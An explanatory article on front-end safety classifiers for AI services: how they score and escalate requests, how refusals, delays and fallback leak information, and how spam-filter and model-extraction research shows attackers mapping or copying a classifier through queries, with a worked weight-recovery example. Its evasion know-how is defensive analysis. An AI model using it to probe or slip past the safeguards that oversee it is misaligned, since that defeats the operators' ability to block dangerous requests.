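# Front-end safety classifiers: can attackers map them by asking, and what happens when they do?

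## How a front-end classifier decides what gets checked

A front-end safety classifier is a small machine-learning model that an AI company puts in front of a much more powerful one. It scores how likely each request, or each request together with its answer, is to be harmful. Most requests go straight through, but if the score is high enough to flag a request, the service may refuse it, run a slower and more careful check, or have a weaker model answer it. AI companies use these classifiers largely to catch requests about cyberattacks and biological weapons, where a capable model could really help somebody planning harm. Email providers have filtered spam in much the same way for decades.

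Anyone who can send requests can try many variants of one request, note which get through, and learn something about where the classifier's boundary lies. How much harm this can do depends partly on the classifier and partly on the systems behind it.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe classifiers that Google DeepMind developed to spot requests for help with cyberattacks. The decision rule fits on one line. The classifier flags a request $x$ if

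$$\sigma(f(x) + b) > \tau$$

Here $f(x)$ is a raw number that the classifier computes from the request, $b$ is a constant it learns in training, and $\sigma$ is a function that converts the result to a score between 0 and 1. The operator chooses the threshold, $\tau$. If all possible requests were spread out over a plane, the threshold would define a line, called the decision boundary, separating flagged requests from passed ones.

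A classifier can flag a harmless request, which is a false positive, or let a harmful one pass, which is a miss. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false positives. *CTO* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) measured this tradeoff on a compact cybersecurity model with a fast built-in classifier. The test set was 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless requests from WildJailbreak, a public collection written in the style of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get an AI system to do what its safeguards should prevent. At a threshold of 0.3, the classifier caught 88.9% of the harmful requests and wrongly flagged 6.7% of the harmless ones. At 0.2, it caught 95.5% and wrongly flagged 16.2%.

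That may look like a good bargain, but real traffic has a very different mix from a test set in which nine requests in ten are attacks. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is harmful. A million requests then contain 100 harmful ones. At the higher threshold the classifier would catch about 89 of them and flag some 67,000 harmless requests along the way. Lowering the threshold would catch about seven more, at the price of roughly 95,000 more false positives. (The harmless requests in WildJailbreak resemble attacks, so ordinary traffic should set off far fewer alarms than this. The lopsidedness remains.)

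Kramár and colleagues accounted for this concern when choosing their threshold. They weighted a percentage point of false positives on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a percentage point of misses. They gave false positives on harmless security questions that look like attacks less than half the weight of misses. An operator who worries more about a single miss than about annoying many customers can instead deliberately flag requests that are probably harmless, to leave a safety margin. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes the safeguards on those models as "intentionally broad".

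The first check uses a small model because it has to run on every request, although a large model would understand the requests better. Kramár and colleagues note that monitoring all traffic with a comparably capable language model could double the cost of the service. Their own classifiers are probes, which read the internal activations of the model they protect. The protected model computes those activations anyway, so a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model classifier. Speed matters too. The classifier that Mayoral-Vilches tested needs about 8 milliseconds per request, because it produces a score without writing any text.

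Small classifiers save computation, but they tend to lose accuracy on inputs unlike their training data. The simplest probe that Kramár and colleagues tested, a linear probe that averages its readings over the whole input, missed 99.1% of attacks placed inside very long stretches of computer code, because the harmful part was too small a share of the average. A redesigned probe missed only 3.0% of the same attacks, compared with 6.1% for a full language model. Small classifiers can therefore perform well, but someone has to anticipate this kind of weakness before an attacker does.

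### What follows a flag, and what the sender learns

The simplest outcome is a refusal. Anthropic's API marks a declined request as a refusal and usually names a policy area, such as "cyber" or "bio", according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. The sender gets no score. This is close to what security researchers call a label-only answer, which reveals the decision but not how close the input was to the threshold. Other services return more information. Microsoft's *Content filtering* describes a filter that grades text as safe, low, medium or high in severity and can return the grade to the developer who sent it. A developer who reworded a blocked text could then see its grade drop from high to medium, and would know the rewording was working well before any text got through.

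Anthropic also bills for some refusals, even when the sender receives no output, and says it does this to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. Each query, meaning one input sent to see how the system responds, then costs the attacker money. Honest users can be charged too, so Anthropic bills for refusals only in categories where it measures few false positives.

Escalation means sending a request on from a lightweight check to a more careful one. According to OpenAI, users of its coding tool Codex see a notice that the request "requires additional safety checks", wait longer than usual, and then receive either the answer or a message that the content can't be shown. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* describes the same arrangement in ChatGPT. This sequence reveals more than a refusal does. An immediate answer means the request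 probably never triggered the first check, while a delayed answer means it triggered the first check but passed the second, so an attacker can work on the two stages separately. Removing the notice would not fully solve the problem, because the delay is also a hint. After a run of risky requests, though, OpenAI may put every request from an account through the additional checks, whatever the subject, and a delay then reveals little about any particular request.

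A service can also answer a flagged request with a less capable model, which is called fallback. Anthropic uses it in Claude Fable 5, and OpenAI used a version of it for GPT-5.3-Codex, sending high-risk traffic to a model with weaker cyber skills (OpenAI, *Cyber Safety*). If the service labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it, the sender learns as much as from a refusal. If the service hides the switch, the attacker has to guess from the quality of the answers, which is slower and less reliable, but honest users aren't told about the switch either. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that Anthropic at first downgraded some requests about AI development without telling anyone and, within days of complaints from researchers, agreed to make the switch visible.

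Silent logging, in which the service answers as usual and records the flag, reveals the least about the classifier. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes such a scheme for business customers without a zero-retention agreement. OpenAI suspends access to the model and returns an error code only after suspicious activity crosses certain thresholds. The sender can't locate the classifier's boundary from any single response, and after the suspension it is hard to work out which requests counted. The drawback is that the service has already answered the flagged requests by then.

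### Checks in series and checks in parallel

Few operators rely on one check, and the connection between the checks determines how much each is worth.

In a series, or cascade, one classifier checks everything, and a second, which uses more compute, checks only what the first escalates. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers work like this, with about a tenth of traffic reaching the second stage, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). Because a flag from the first stage doesn't by itself cause a refusal, the operator can set that stage's threshold low, so that it flags many requests, and leave the second stage to clear the harmless ones.

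Take a first stage that catches 95% of harmful requests and a second stage that catches 98% of those it receives. Together they catch

$$0.95 \times 0.98 = 0.931$$

or 93.1%, which is less than the first stage catches alone. It could not be otherwise. A harmful request that the first stage lets pass never arrives at the second, so the second stage can lose catches and cannot add any. Even a perfect second stage would leave the total at 95%. Now suppose that an attacker finds a way of wording requests that cuts the first figure from 95% to 10%. The total becomes 0.10 × 0.98, or 9.8%. With a perfect second stage it would be 10%.

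When checks run in parallel, each one reads every request and the service blocks any request that at least one check flags, so a harmful request gets through only if every check misses it. If the same two classifiers run in parallel and their errors are independent, meaning that a miss by one doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other, together they miss 5% of 2%, or 0.1%, of harmful requests. After the attack raises the first classifier's miss rate to 90%, the joint miss rate is 90% of 2%, or 1.8%, provided the new wording doesn't affect the second classifier.

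| Arrangement | Caught before the attack | Caught after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Series | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Parallel, with independent errors | 99.9% | 98.2% |

Parallel checks use more compute because the more compute-intensive classifier now has to read everything. They also produce more false positives because a single check is enough to flag an input. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, assembled seven safeguards around one open model and found that the stack wrongly refused 83% of harmless test prompts, compared with the 60% they would have expected from each safeguard's separate rate.

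The bigger trouble is the assumption of independence. Safety engineers often picture layers of defence as slices of Swiss cheese, and as *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) puts the point, accidents happen when the holes line up. Alotaibi and Ahmed give the exact formula for two checks that read the same input. With $m_1$ and $m_2$ for their miss rates, it comes to

$$P(\text{both miss}) = m_1 m_2 + \rho\, s_1 s_2$$

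where $s_1$ is the square root of $m_1(1-m_1)$, and $s_2$ is the same quantity for the second check. The correlation $\rho$ measures how far the two tend to miss the same things. Simple multiplication is the special case in which $\rho$ is zero.

Different checks can miss many of the same cases. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) ran several checks on the same 560 dangerous actions that an AI agent might attempt, such as deleting a database. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of them. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed 1.1%, but both missed 5.2%, a correlation of about 0.43. Pairing a judge with a list of fixed text-matching rules worked much better than pairing it with the other judge. The rules alone missed 13.4%, more than either judge, but they failed on different cases, so the rules and judge together missed only 1.3%, almost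 exactly what independent errors would produce.

We can't tell from Yang's data whether language models share a blind spot, because some dangerous actions are harder to recognise than others, and even two checks built in complete isolation would tend to miss the hard ones together. Difficulty explained 32% to 62% of the link between the judges, depending on how Yang measured difficulty and counted misses. The cause may matter less to an operator than the need to test the checks together to measure their joint miss rate.

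### Escalating only the uncertain middle

The first classifier in a cascade can send only some of the requests it flags for further review. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds. Requests that score below the lower threshold pass, those above the upper one count as attacks without further review, and only those in between go to a language model. When about 8% of requests went to the language model, the combination made fewer weighted errors than either classifier alone, though the error bars are wide.

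The system Mayoral-Vilches describes sent requests that scored between 0.3 and 0.7 to a second check, in which the same model wrote out a verdict. Outside that band, the system flagged anything that scored above 0.2.

| Set-up | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Share sent to the second check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast classifier, threshold 0.3 | 88.9% | 6.7% | none |
| Fast classifier, threshold 0.2 | 95.5% | 16.2% | none |
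| Band from 0.3 to 0.7 escalated | 94.4% | 14.8% | about 34% |
| Second check on everything | 96.6% | 14.3% | all |

The band set-up could never flag a request that scored below 0.2, so the 95.5% in the second row was its ceiling, and it landed just under. Compared with that row, the second check cleared three harmless requests out of 34 and let through about 1% of the harmful ones. That is a poor return on this test. Mayoral-Vilches concludes that a cascade beats both of its parts when they err on different cases, and that otherwise it mainly saves money. The average cost of a request is

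$$c_1 + p\,c_2$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the costs of the first and second check and $p$ is the share of requests that go on to the second.

If the same system had escalated everything above 0.2, as in the other design, about 88% of this attack-heavy test set would have gone to the slow check instead of 34%. Escalating only the middle band means that high scores aren't reviewed, so a harmless request that scores 0.9 gets no second check. A wider band restores some of that review. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes a similar pipeline in which a wider margin sends more requests on, costs more and misses less.

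Each design skips the second check when a request scores below its threshold, so an attacker has much the same task against both, which is to get a harmful request to score below that threshold.

### Fixed tests and attackers who search

The rates so far come from test sets written in advance, but real attackers try something, look at the result, and change their next attempt.

Rewriting an attack just once can make a classifier much more likely to miss it. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further work missed 8.6% of plainly worded attacks. When another model rewrote each attack once as part of a story, without any feedback from the probe, the miss rate rose to 42.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model doing the same job, went from 8.6% to 20.7%, so an operator who tested only the plain versions would have seen no difference between the two classifiers.

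Repetition adds to this. Imagine a classifier that misses 2% of harmful inputs, and an attacker who tries 100 different wordings of one request. If the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be

$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87$$

Real attempts are not independent. Variants of one request resemble each other, which lowers the chance that at least one gets through, but an attacker who learns from each response can raise that chance well above what blind guessing would achieve. The attacker has to succeed only once, because a wording that works can be reused. A wording that works across most harmful requests in a domain is a universal jailbreak, and an attacker who has one can make those requests without searching again.

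Alotaibi and Ahmed ran searches of this kind against each of their seven safeguards. One safeguard, a probe, scored harmful prompts above harmless ones 93% of the time under ordinary conditions. It blocked none of the attack prompts, because the search had pushed their scores into the range the probe gives to harmless text. The strongest safeguard, a separate model trained to judge prompts and answers, held attack success to 3% against one search method, but a second method with a thirtieth of the search budget succeeded 19% of the time. A miss rate therefore depends on both the classifier and the attacker, so a rate measured against one attacker can't simply be applied to another. Yang makes a similar reservation about the agent checks, which weren't tested against an attacker who adapted to them. Even without one, switching to actions from a field the rules didn't cover raised the rule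 list's miss rate to 52.9%.

### One component, and what an attacker wants from it

A single point of failure is a component whose defeat is enough for harm, whatever the other components do. In a cascade, the first stage is the most likely one. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a paper on a family of open safety classifiers, warns that "a single guard is a single point of failure" and recommends running a small model on every request and a larger one on the uncertain cases. This helps when the small model is uncertain, but a harmful request that it confidently scores as harmless never reaches the larger model, so the first stage remains a single point of failure.

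A front-end classifier is a single point of failure unless another defence, one that doesn't wait for the classifier's flag, can stop the harm it misses. The powerful model behind it may refuse the request because its developer trained it to, a separate check may read every answer before it goes out, or the operator may watch accounts over time. An extra layer adds no protection against a trick that defeats both it and the classifier. A missed request also does little damage if the model that receives it can't help with it.

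Attackers usually have only black-box access, meaning they can send inputs and see responses but can't look inside the system. Their most modest aim is to get one harmful input past the classifier. Changing a harmful input until it passes is called evasion, and a handful of queries may be enough to do it once.

A more patient attacker may want to map the decision boundary by learning which words, topics or formats raise or lower the score. This takes many more queries, especially when each returns only a label, but it lets the attacker write new inputs that pass without starting the search over each time.

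The third aim is to copy the classifier. In model extraction, the attacker collects the classifier's decisions on a large number of inputs and trains a substitute model to give the same answers. The copy will be imperfect, and the original may still block an input that gets past the copy. But the attacker can test as many inputs on the copy as they like, free of charge, and the operator sees only the queries used to build it and, later, the finished attack.

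## Spam filters: the first theory of learning a filter by asking it

Email providers faced this problem about twenty years before AI companies did. By 2004, spam filters typically learned from examples of spam and legitimate mail, and spammers were already changing their messages to get past them. Researchers studying this contest developed the first theory of how much an attacker can learn from a classifier's answers.

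### How a statistical filter scores words

*A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) describes an early way to build a spam filter from word counts. Graham counted how often each word appeared in about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones, then used the counts to estimate the probability that a message containing a given word was spam. The probability was 0.99 for "madam" and 0.01 for "Perl", a programming language, because much of Graham's legitimate mail was about programming. For each new message, the filter combined the fifteen word probabilities furthest from 0.5 and blocked the message if the result was above 0.9. On Graham's own mail, it missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and had no false positives.

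The common version of this method, naive Bayes, treats each word as a separate piece of evidence. It computes

$$\log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legit})}+\sum_i \log\frac{P(x_i\mid\text{spam})}{P(x_i\mid\text{legit})}$$

where $x_i$ records whether word $i$ is present. Each word therefore has a fixed weight, which is positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. The filter adds up the weights and compares the total with a threshold. A classifier that works this way is a linear classifier.

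Because the filter adds up evidence from different words, words typical of legitimate mail can cancel out words typical of spam. One of Graham's example spams scored 0.9027, just enough for the filter to block it. By the same calculation, inserting the word "perl" would have cut its score to about 0.02.

Graham thought spammers would struggle to exploit this because the most innocent words differ from one recipient to the next, and spammers "have no way of figuring out what they are" (quoted in Graham-Cumming, 2006, *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*). Two years after Graham's essay, Graham-Cumming found a way, using feedback on which messages got through. Without feedback, adding random words got only 0.04% of test spams past a filter called POPFile. To get the feedback, Graham-Cumming sent 10,000 spams with random words to a single user, each with a hidden image that reported back when the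 message got through, and trained a second filter on the reports. This produced a short list of words that could get a spam past the original filter. The attack was too laborious to be practical, and a mail program that doesn't load remote images defeats it.

### Classification as a game

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, were the first to formally model spam filtering as a game in which both the filter and the spammer have something to lose. In their main experiments, the spammer gains 20 points when a spam message gets through and loses 1 point for each word added. If a message scores above the filter's threshold, the spammer's best move is to close the gap with the changes that lose the fewest points, or to leave the message unchanged if those changes would lose more than 20.

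In a test on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spams from a linguistics mailing list, an ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the spams. When the spammer could add up to 20 words to each spam, the filter missed all 481.

Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that accounts for the disguise. For each incoming message, it estimates the total probability of all the original spams that an optimal spammer would have turned into that message. This filter missed 93 disguised spams and had no false positives, so it did about as well as the ordinary filter did with no attack. It recovered less of the lost performance when the spammer replaced words with synonyms, missing 164 spams where the ordinary filter missed 408.

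When the spammer and the filter kept adapting to each other, their strategies never stabilized. Words that the spammer had overused came to count as evidence of spam, so the spammer dropped them, and after a while they stopped counting against a message.

All of this assumes that both players know everything about each other, including the filter's weights. A real spammer has to learn the weights or find a way to do without them.

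### The attacker's problem, stated exactly

In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek assumed that the attacker has to learn about the filter by querying it, rather than knowing it perfectly from the start. Their attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it accepts. The attacker can then submit any other message, but learns only whether the filter blocks or accepts it.

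The attacker also has an ideal message, $x^a$, which is the spam that would sell best if nobody were filtering. Every departure from it costs something:

$$a(x)=\sum_i a_i\,|x_i-x_i^a|$$

Here $a_i$ is the cost of changing feature $i$ by one unit. Removing the name of the product would cost a lot, while adding a stray word at the bottom would cost little. If $c(x)=0$ means that the filter accepts message $x$, then the cheapest possible evasion costs

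$$\text{MAC}(c,a)=\min_{x:\,c(x)=0} a(x)$$

Lowd and Meek call a family of classifiers ACRE learnable (from "adversarial classifier reverse engineering") if some algorithm always finds an accepted message at the minimal adversarial cost (MAC) with a polynomial number of queries. Polynomial means that doubling the number of features multiplies the queries by at most a roughly fixed factor, whereas with exponential growth it would square them. The number of queries may also grow with the number of digits needed to write down the classifier and the starting messages. The family is ACRE $k$-learnable if the algorithm can find an accepted message at no more than $k$ times the MAC.

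Under this definition, the attacker only needs to find one good message that the filter lets through, and doesn't have to learn the whole decision boundary.

For linear classifiers whose features can take any numerical value, Lowd and Meek prove that an attacker can get within a factor of $1+\epsilon$ of the minimum cost, however small $\epsilon$ is. This is because, when costs add up feature by feature, the attacker can do no better than to change only the feature that moves the score most per unit of cost. So the attacker needs only the relative sizes of the weights, and can find them by changing one feature at a time until the classifier's answer flips.

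### A worked example with six words

Suppose a spam filter assigns a weight to each of six words. It adds a word's weight every time the word appears in a message and blocks any message that scores above 11. The attacker knows the six words but not the weights or the threshold. The filter blocks "pills free click" and accepts "meeting thanks lunch".

The attacker begins by turning the blocked message into the accepted one, a word at a time. The filter still blocks the message after the attacker removes "click", but accepts it once "free" is also gone and only "pills" remains. After these two queries, the attacker knows that "free" must have a positive weight, because removing it got the message accepted. Lowd and Meek use the term "sign witness" for a pair of messages like this, which differ in one feature and get different answers.

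The attacker can now measure the other words against "free". The filter will certainly block a message with "pills" and 20 copies of "free", since one copy was enough. The attacker uses five queries to add 128 copies of each of the other five words to this message, one word at a time. "Meeting" and "thanks" get it through, so their weights are negative. The attacker then looks for the smallest number of copies that works, trying 64 first, then 32 if that works or 96 if it doesn't, and so on. Seven queries per word show that it takes 25 copies of "meeting" or 49 of "thanks".

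That leaves "pills", "click" and "lunch". The attacker takes a message with "pills" and 25 copies of "meeting", which the filter accepts, and adds 128 copies of one remaining word at a time. These three queries show that "pills" and "click" have positive weights. "Lunch" has no effect in either direction, so the attacker treats its weight as zero. Another fourteen queries show that it takes 13 extra copies of "pills" or 52 of "click" to cross the boundary.

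| Word | Hidden weight | Weight relative to "free" | Copies that balance 20 of "free" | Attacker's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| free | +5 | 1 | 20 | 1 |
| pills | +8 | 1.6 | 13 | 1.54 |
| click | +2 | 0.4 | 52 | 0.38 |
| lunch | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
| thanks | −2 | −0.4 | 49 | −0.41 |
| meeting | −4 | −0.8 | 25 | −0.80 |

The total is 2 + 5 + 14 + 3 + 14, or 38 yes-or-no answers, and every estimate is within about 4% of the true value. Doubling the precision would take roughly one more query per word. The attacker can work out, without another query, that adding two copies of "meeting" will get the original spam through. One more query would show that a single copy is enough.

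### When a word is only present or absent

Many spam filters record only whether a word is present, so repeating it does nothing and the yardstick no longer works. In the six-word filter, "click" would now matter only in a message that scores above 9 and no higher than 11 without it. Leaving "lunch" aside, the only combination of the other words that scores in that range is "pills", "free" and "thanks", which add up to 11.

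With thousands of words, finding the right combination can amount to the subset sum problem, which is to pick numbers from a list that add up exactly to a target. Lowd and Meek use this to prove that deciding whether a given word ever affects the outcome is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

An attacker can still do well without knowing, though. Suppose every added or removed word counts equally. The attacker starts from the accepted message and lists the changes that separate it from the ideal spam. The attacker then repeatedly tries to shorten the list, either by undoing one change or by replacing two changes with a single new one, and keeps any version that the filter accepts. When no such step works, the remaining list is at most twice as long as the shortest possible one.

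To see why, suppose that some accepted message needed fewer than half as many changes. The attacker's list has no slack, because undoing any one of its changes makes the filter block the message. So the shorter list has to achieve at least as much with fewer than half the changes, and its best change must lower the score by more than the two weakest changes on the attacker's list put together. Swapping those two for that one would have left an accepted message, and the search would not have stopped. (The full proof also deals with changes that appear on both lists.)

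Lowd and Meek tested a faster version of this search on two linear filters, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, which set their weights differently. They trained both on 500,000 Hotmail messages labelled by their recipients. The filters used almost 290,000 features, but the attacker was mostly limited to changing 23,000 ordinary English words. The median disguise needed 23 changes against naive Bayes and 10 against maximum entropy. More than half of the disguises used at most 17% more changes than the minimum possible, and none used more than 50% more, well within the theorem's limit of 100%.

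The median search used 261,000 queries against naive Bayes and 119,000 against maximum entropy to disguise one message. Restricting the attacker to 1,000 common words cut these medians to 25,000 and 10,000 but made the disguises somewhat longer. The medians exclude the 16% of naive Bayes runs and 28% of maximum entropy runs in which the attacker never found an initial pair of messages on opposite sides of the boundary.

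### Good words

A spammer with millions of messages to send would rather have one list of words that works for most of them. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (also 2005), Lowd and Meek measured how long such a list has to be. They set both filters to block 10% of legitimate mail and counted the words an attacker must add to get half of the blocked spam through.

A passive attacker, who sends no test messages, has to guess which words to add to spam. Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because so many real spammers had already tried them. The best guesses were words common in ordinary English writing, such as news articles or online discussions, but rare in spam.

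An active attacker first finds a message that the filter only just blocks. The quick method adds dictionary words to this message one at a time and keeps those that get it through. A slower method also ranks the words by adding a good word and a bad word together. If the message passes, the good word must outweigh the bad one.

| Attack | Words needed, naive Bayes | Queries | Words needed, maximum entropy | Queries |
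|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| Active, first good words found | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Active, best good words | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

The maximum entropy filter had 31% fewer misses than naive Bayes on ordinary mail. But it was much easier to defeat with queries, because it gave some words very large weights and an attacker could find those words. Retraining it to use smaller weights forced the attacker to add 60% to 100% more words, but it was still easier to defeat than naive Bayes.

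Lowd and Meek considered several defences. Checking messages for lists of unrelated words doesn't help much, because an attacker can work the words into plausible sentences. Giving some wrong answers at random hurts honest users and doesn't help much either, since the attacker can repeat each test and average the results.

Frequent retraining was the one defence they found effective. They added good words to the spam in a set of 5,000 messages to disguise it, put those messages into the training data with extra weight, and tested the retrained filters on new messages. Before retraining, the attack with the best words had made naive Bayes block 87% less spam and maximum entropy 99.9% less. After retraining, both filters blocked about as much disguised spam as they had originally blocked undisguised spam.

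This result is encouraging but preliminary, because the experiment didn't include an attacker who queries the retrained filter for a new list. Lowd and Meek write that they "assume (and hope!)" that filters can retrain faster than spammers can search. Retraining on disguised spam can also make a filter treat innocent words as signs of spam. Graham-Cumming describes a 2004 experiment by Stern, Mason and Shepherd in which spammers' use of common words had this effect. The share of blocked messages that really were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

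### Evasion without a map

A linear filter has a flat boundary, which is about the easiest shape to learn. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues extended the theory to curved boundaries in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010). Their results cover any classifier whose blocked or accepted region is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it, as in a disc but not a crescent. This includes linear filters and detectors that accept everything within some distance of normal behaviour and flag the rest.

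Suppose that the blocked region is convex and that costs add up feature by feature, as in Lowd and Meek's definition. The attacker picks a cost and tests the messages that spend all of it on a single feature, up or down. With $D$ features, there are $2D$ of these. If the classifier blocks all of them, then by convexity it also blocks everything in between, so no evasion exists at that cost or below. If it accepts one of them, the attacker has an evasion at that cost. Either way the range of possible minimum costs shrinks, and the attacker tries again in the middle of what is left, on a logarithmic scale. The number of rounds needed to get within a factor of $1+\epsilon$ is

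$$L=\left\lceil \log_2\frac{\log_2 G}{\log_2(1+\epsilon)}\right\rceil$$

where $G$ is the ratio between the highest and lowest possible costs at the start. With 1,000 features, a starting ratio of 1,000 and a target of 10% above the minimum, $L$ is 7, so the attacker needs at most 14,000 queries. No method can guarantee success with fewer than 1,000.

Reconstructing the whole boundary of a general convex region can take exponentially many queries in $D$. The search avoids this because it leaves most of the boundary unexplored. A boundary that is too complicated to map therefore offers an operator little reassurance.

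The theory is less alarming when the accepted region is the convex one, because the known method then takes on the order of $D^5$ queries for $D$ features. That counts as efficient in theory, but with 1,000 features the method would take about $10^{15}$ queries.

The way the attacker measures cost also matters. Suppose that the blocked region is convex and cost is ordinary straight-line distance. Nelson and colleagues prove that any method then needs, in the worst case, at least

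$$\left(\frac{(1+\epsilon)^2}{(1+\epsilon)^2-1}\right)^{(D-2)/2}$$

queries. For 100 features and a target of 10% above the minimum, this is more than $10^{37}$. For an attacker who would settle for twice the minimum, the same formula gives about 1.3 million. Most of the difficulty comes from insisting on a nearly perfect evasion.

Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, dropped the restriction on shape. They prove that if a defender can learn a classifier efficiently from examples, an attacker can learn it efficiently from its outputs. Others later used this attack, called model extraction, against paid prediction services. The guarantee covers only the kind of inputs the attacker collected, so the copy may be wrong about the unusual inputs used in evasion.

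They also looked at switching at random between two classifiers. If the two disagree on a share $\Delta$ of inputs and the defender uses one of them with probability $p$, the best copy still errs on a share

$$\Delta\,\min(p,\,1-p)$$

of them. Two classifiers that disagree on 4% of inputs, chosen by a coin toss, would leave the copy wrong 2% of the time. Good classifiers tend to agree with each other, so the more accurate they are, the less the switching protects them.

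### Which assumptions hold for language-model classifiers

The theorems on evasion count the attacker's queries but not the resources each one takes. They also assume that nobody punishes the attacker for querying, that the filter doesn't change during the attack, and that the attacker knows the features and can set them to any values.

The number of queries an attacker needs mattered even for spam. Lowd and Meek reckon that 100,000 test emails are reasonable for a spammer who wants to get 10 million messages through, while 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. AI companies can deter queries further, as Anthropic does by billing for some refusals and OpenAI by suspending access after suspicious activity. Such searches are also conspicuous, and Nelson and colleagues point out that their queries all radiate from the message the attacker wants to send, which makes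 the attacker's intentions easier to infer. An operator can also retrain a language-model classifier during the search, as an email provider can retrain a spam filter, but in both cases retraining has to outpace the attacker.

The assumption about features fails more completely. A classifier built on a language model doesn't give words fixed weights, because a word's effect depends on the words around it. A linear probe does add up weighted features, but those features are activations inside the protected model, and an outsider can't see them or set them directly. Nelson and colleagues saw the same obstacle in email, where an attacker who knows which feature values would pass the filter still has to write a real message that produces them.

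The cost function also changes. Someone reading spam can ignore thirty strange words at the bottom. A request to an AI system has to get past the classifier and still be intelligible to the model behind it, so padding that gets it through may also spoil the answer. But the attacker can also paraphrase the request, translate it or spread it over several messages, none of which the early theory covered.

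As a result, the small query counts proved by Lowd and Meek, and by Nelson and colleagues, don't carry over to language-model classifiers. Operators can take little reassurance from the large query counts either, because those apply to an attacker who insists on changing the original message almost as little as possible. Somebody trying to get a dangerous answer out of an AI system may not care how long or ugly the prompt is if it works.

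## Paid prediction services: copying a model from its answers

A spammer usually learns only whether a message got through. By 2016, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and a smaller company, BigML, were running prediction services that gave users much more information. Customers could upload data, have the service train a model on it, and then send the model new inputs to get predictions. BigML and Google also let customers charge others for predictions. With each prediction, these services returned a confidence score, the probability the model assigned to that prediction, often to many decimal places.

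*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed that an attacker can use these scores to copy the entire model. The attacker can then stop paying for predictions and, if the model detects spam or fraud, use the copy to work out how to evade it.

### Solving for the weights

The simplest model on offer was logistic regression. Like the linear spam filters, it multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. It then converts the total to a probability:

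$$p=\sigma(w_1x_1+\dots+w_dx_d+\beta),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The attacker doesn't know the $d$ weights or the constant $\beta$, which makes $d+1$ unknowns. But the function $\sigma$ is easy to undo:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=w_1x_1+\dots+w_dx_d+\beta$$

The attacker chose the inputs $x$ and the service returned the score $p$, so each query gave a linear equation in which only the weights and the constant were unknown. Solving for them takes $d+1$ queries, as long as the equations are linearly independent.

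Suppose a toy spam detector counts the links ($x_1$) and exclamation marks ($x_2$) in a message and flags any message that scores above 0.5. The detector has three unknowns, so the attacker sends three messages.

| Links | Exclamation marks | Score returned | $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0474 | −3.00 | $\beta=-3.00$ |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1824 | −1.50 | $w_1+\beta=-1.50$ |
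| 0 | 1 | 0.0759 | −2.50 | $w_2+\beta=-2.50$ |

Subtracting the first equation from the other two gives $w_1=1.50$ and $w_2=0.50$. The detector therefore flags a message when $1.5x_1+0.5x_2$ is greater than 3. The attacker now knows the whole decision boundary without having sent any message that the detector flagged. The six-word spam filter in the previous section took 38 yes-or-no answers to copy approximately. If it had returned scores like these, seven scores would have been enough for an exact copy.

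Tramèr and colleagues tried this on a range of logistic regression models. The attacks took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and every copy agreed with its original on every input they tested. At Google's minimum price of 50 cents per 1,000 queries, the largest of these attacks would have cost less than 10 cents. The amount of training data doesn't affect the price, because the number of queries needed depends only on the number of unknowns in the model.

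Neural networks and models that choose among more than two classes give equations that aren't linear. The attacker can still search numerically for weights that reproduce the scores, much as one trains a model. For a small neural network with 2,225 unknowns, 1,112 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original on 98.2% of test inputs, and 11,125 queries raised this to 99.96%.

Decision trees needed a different attack. A tree applies a series of tests to the input, and each path through the tests ends in a leaf with its own label and score. Tramèr and colleagues used the label and score together to identify the path. By changing one input at a time and checking whether the label or score changed, they could find where the tree splits. BigML also accepted queries with some inputs missing, and answered them from the point in the tree where a missing input stopped it. This let the attacker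 start with an empty query and uncover the tree from the top down. On one tree built from tax data, the top-down method cut the number of queries from 101,057 to 29,609.

They also ran attacks against the live services, using target models that they had trained in their own accounts.

| Service | Model | Training data | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Handwritten digits | 650 | 70 seconds |
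| Amazon | Logistic regression | Census records | 1,485 | 149 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree | Credit applications | 1,150 | 631 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree | Survey on how people like their steak | 4,013 | 2,088 seconds |

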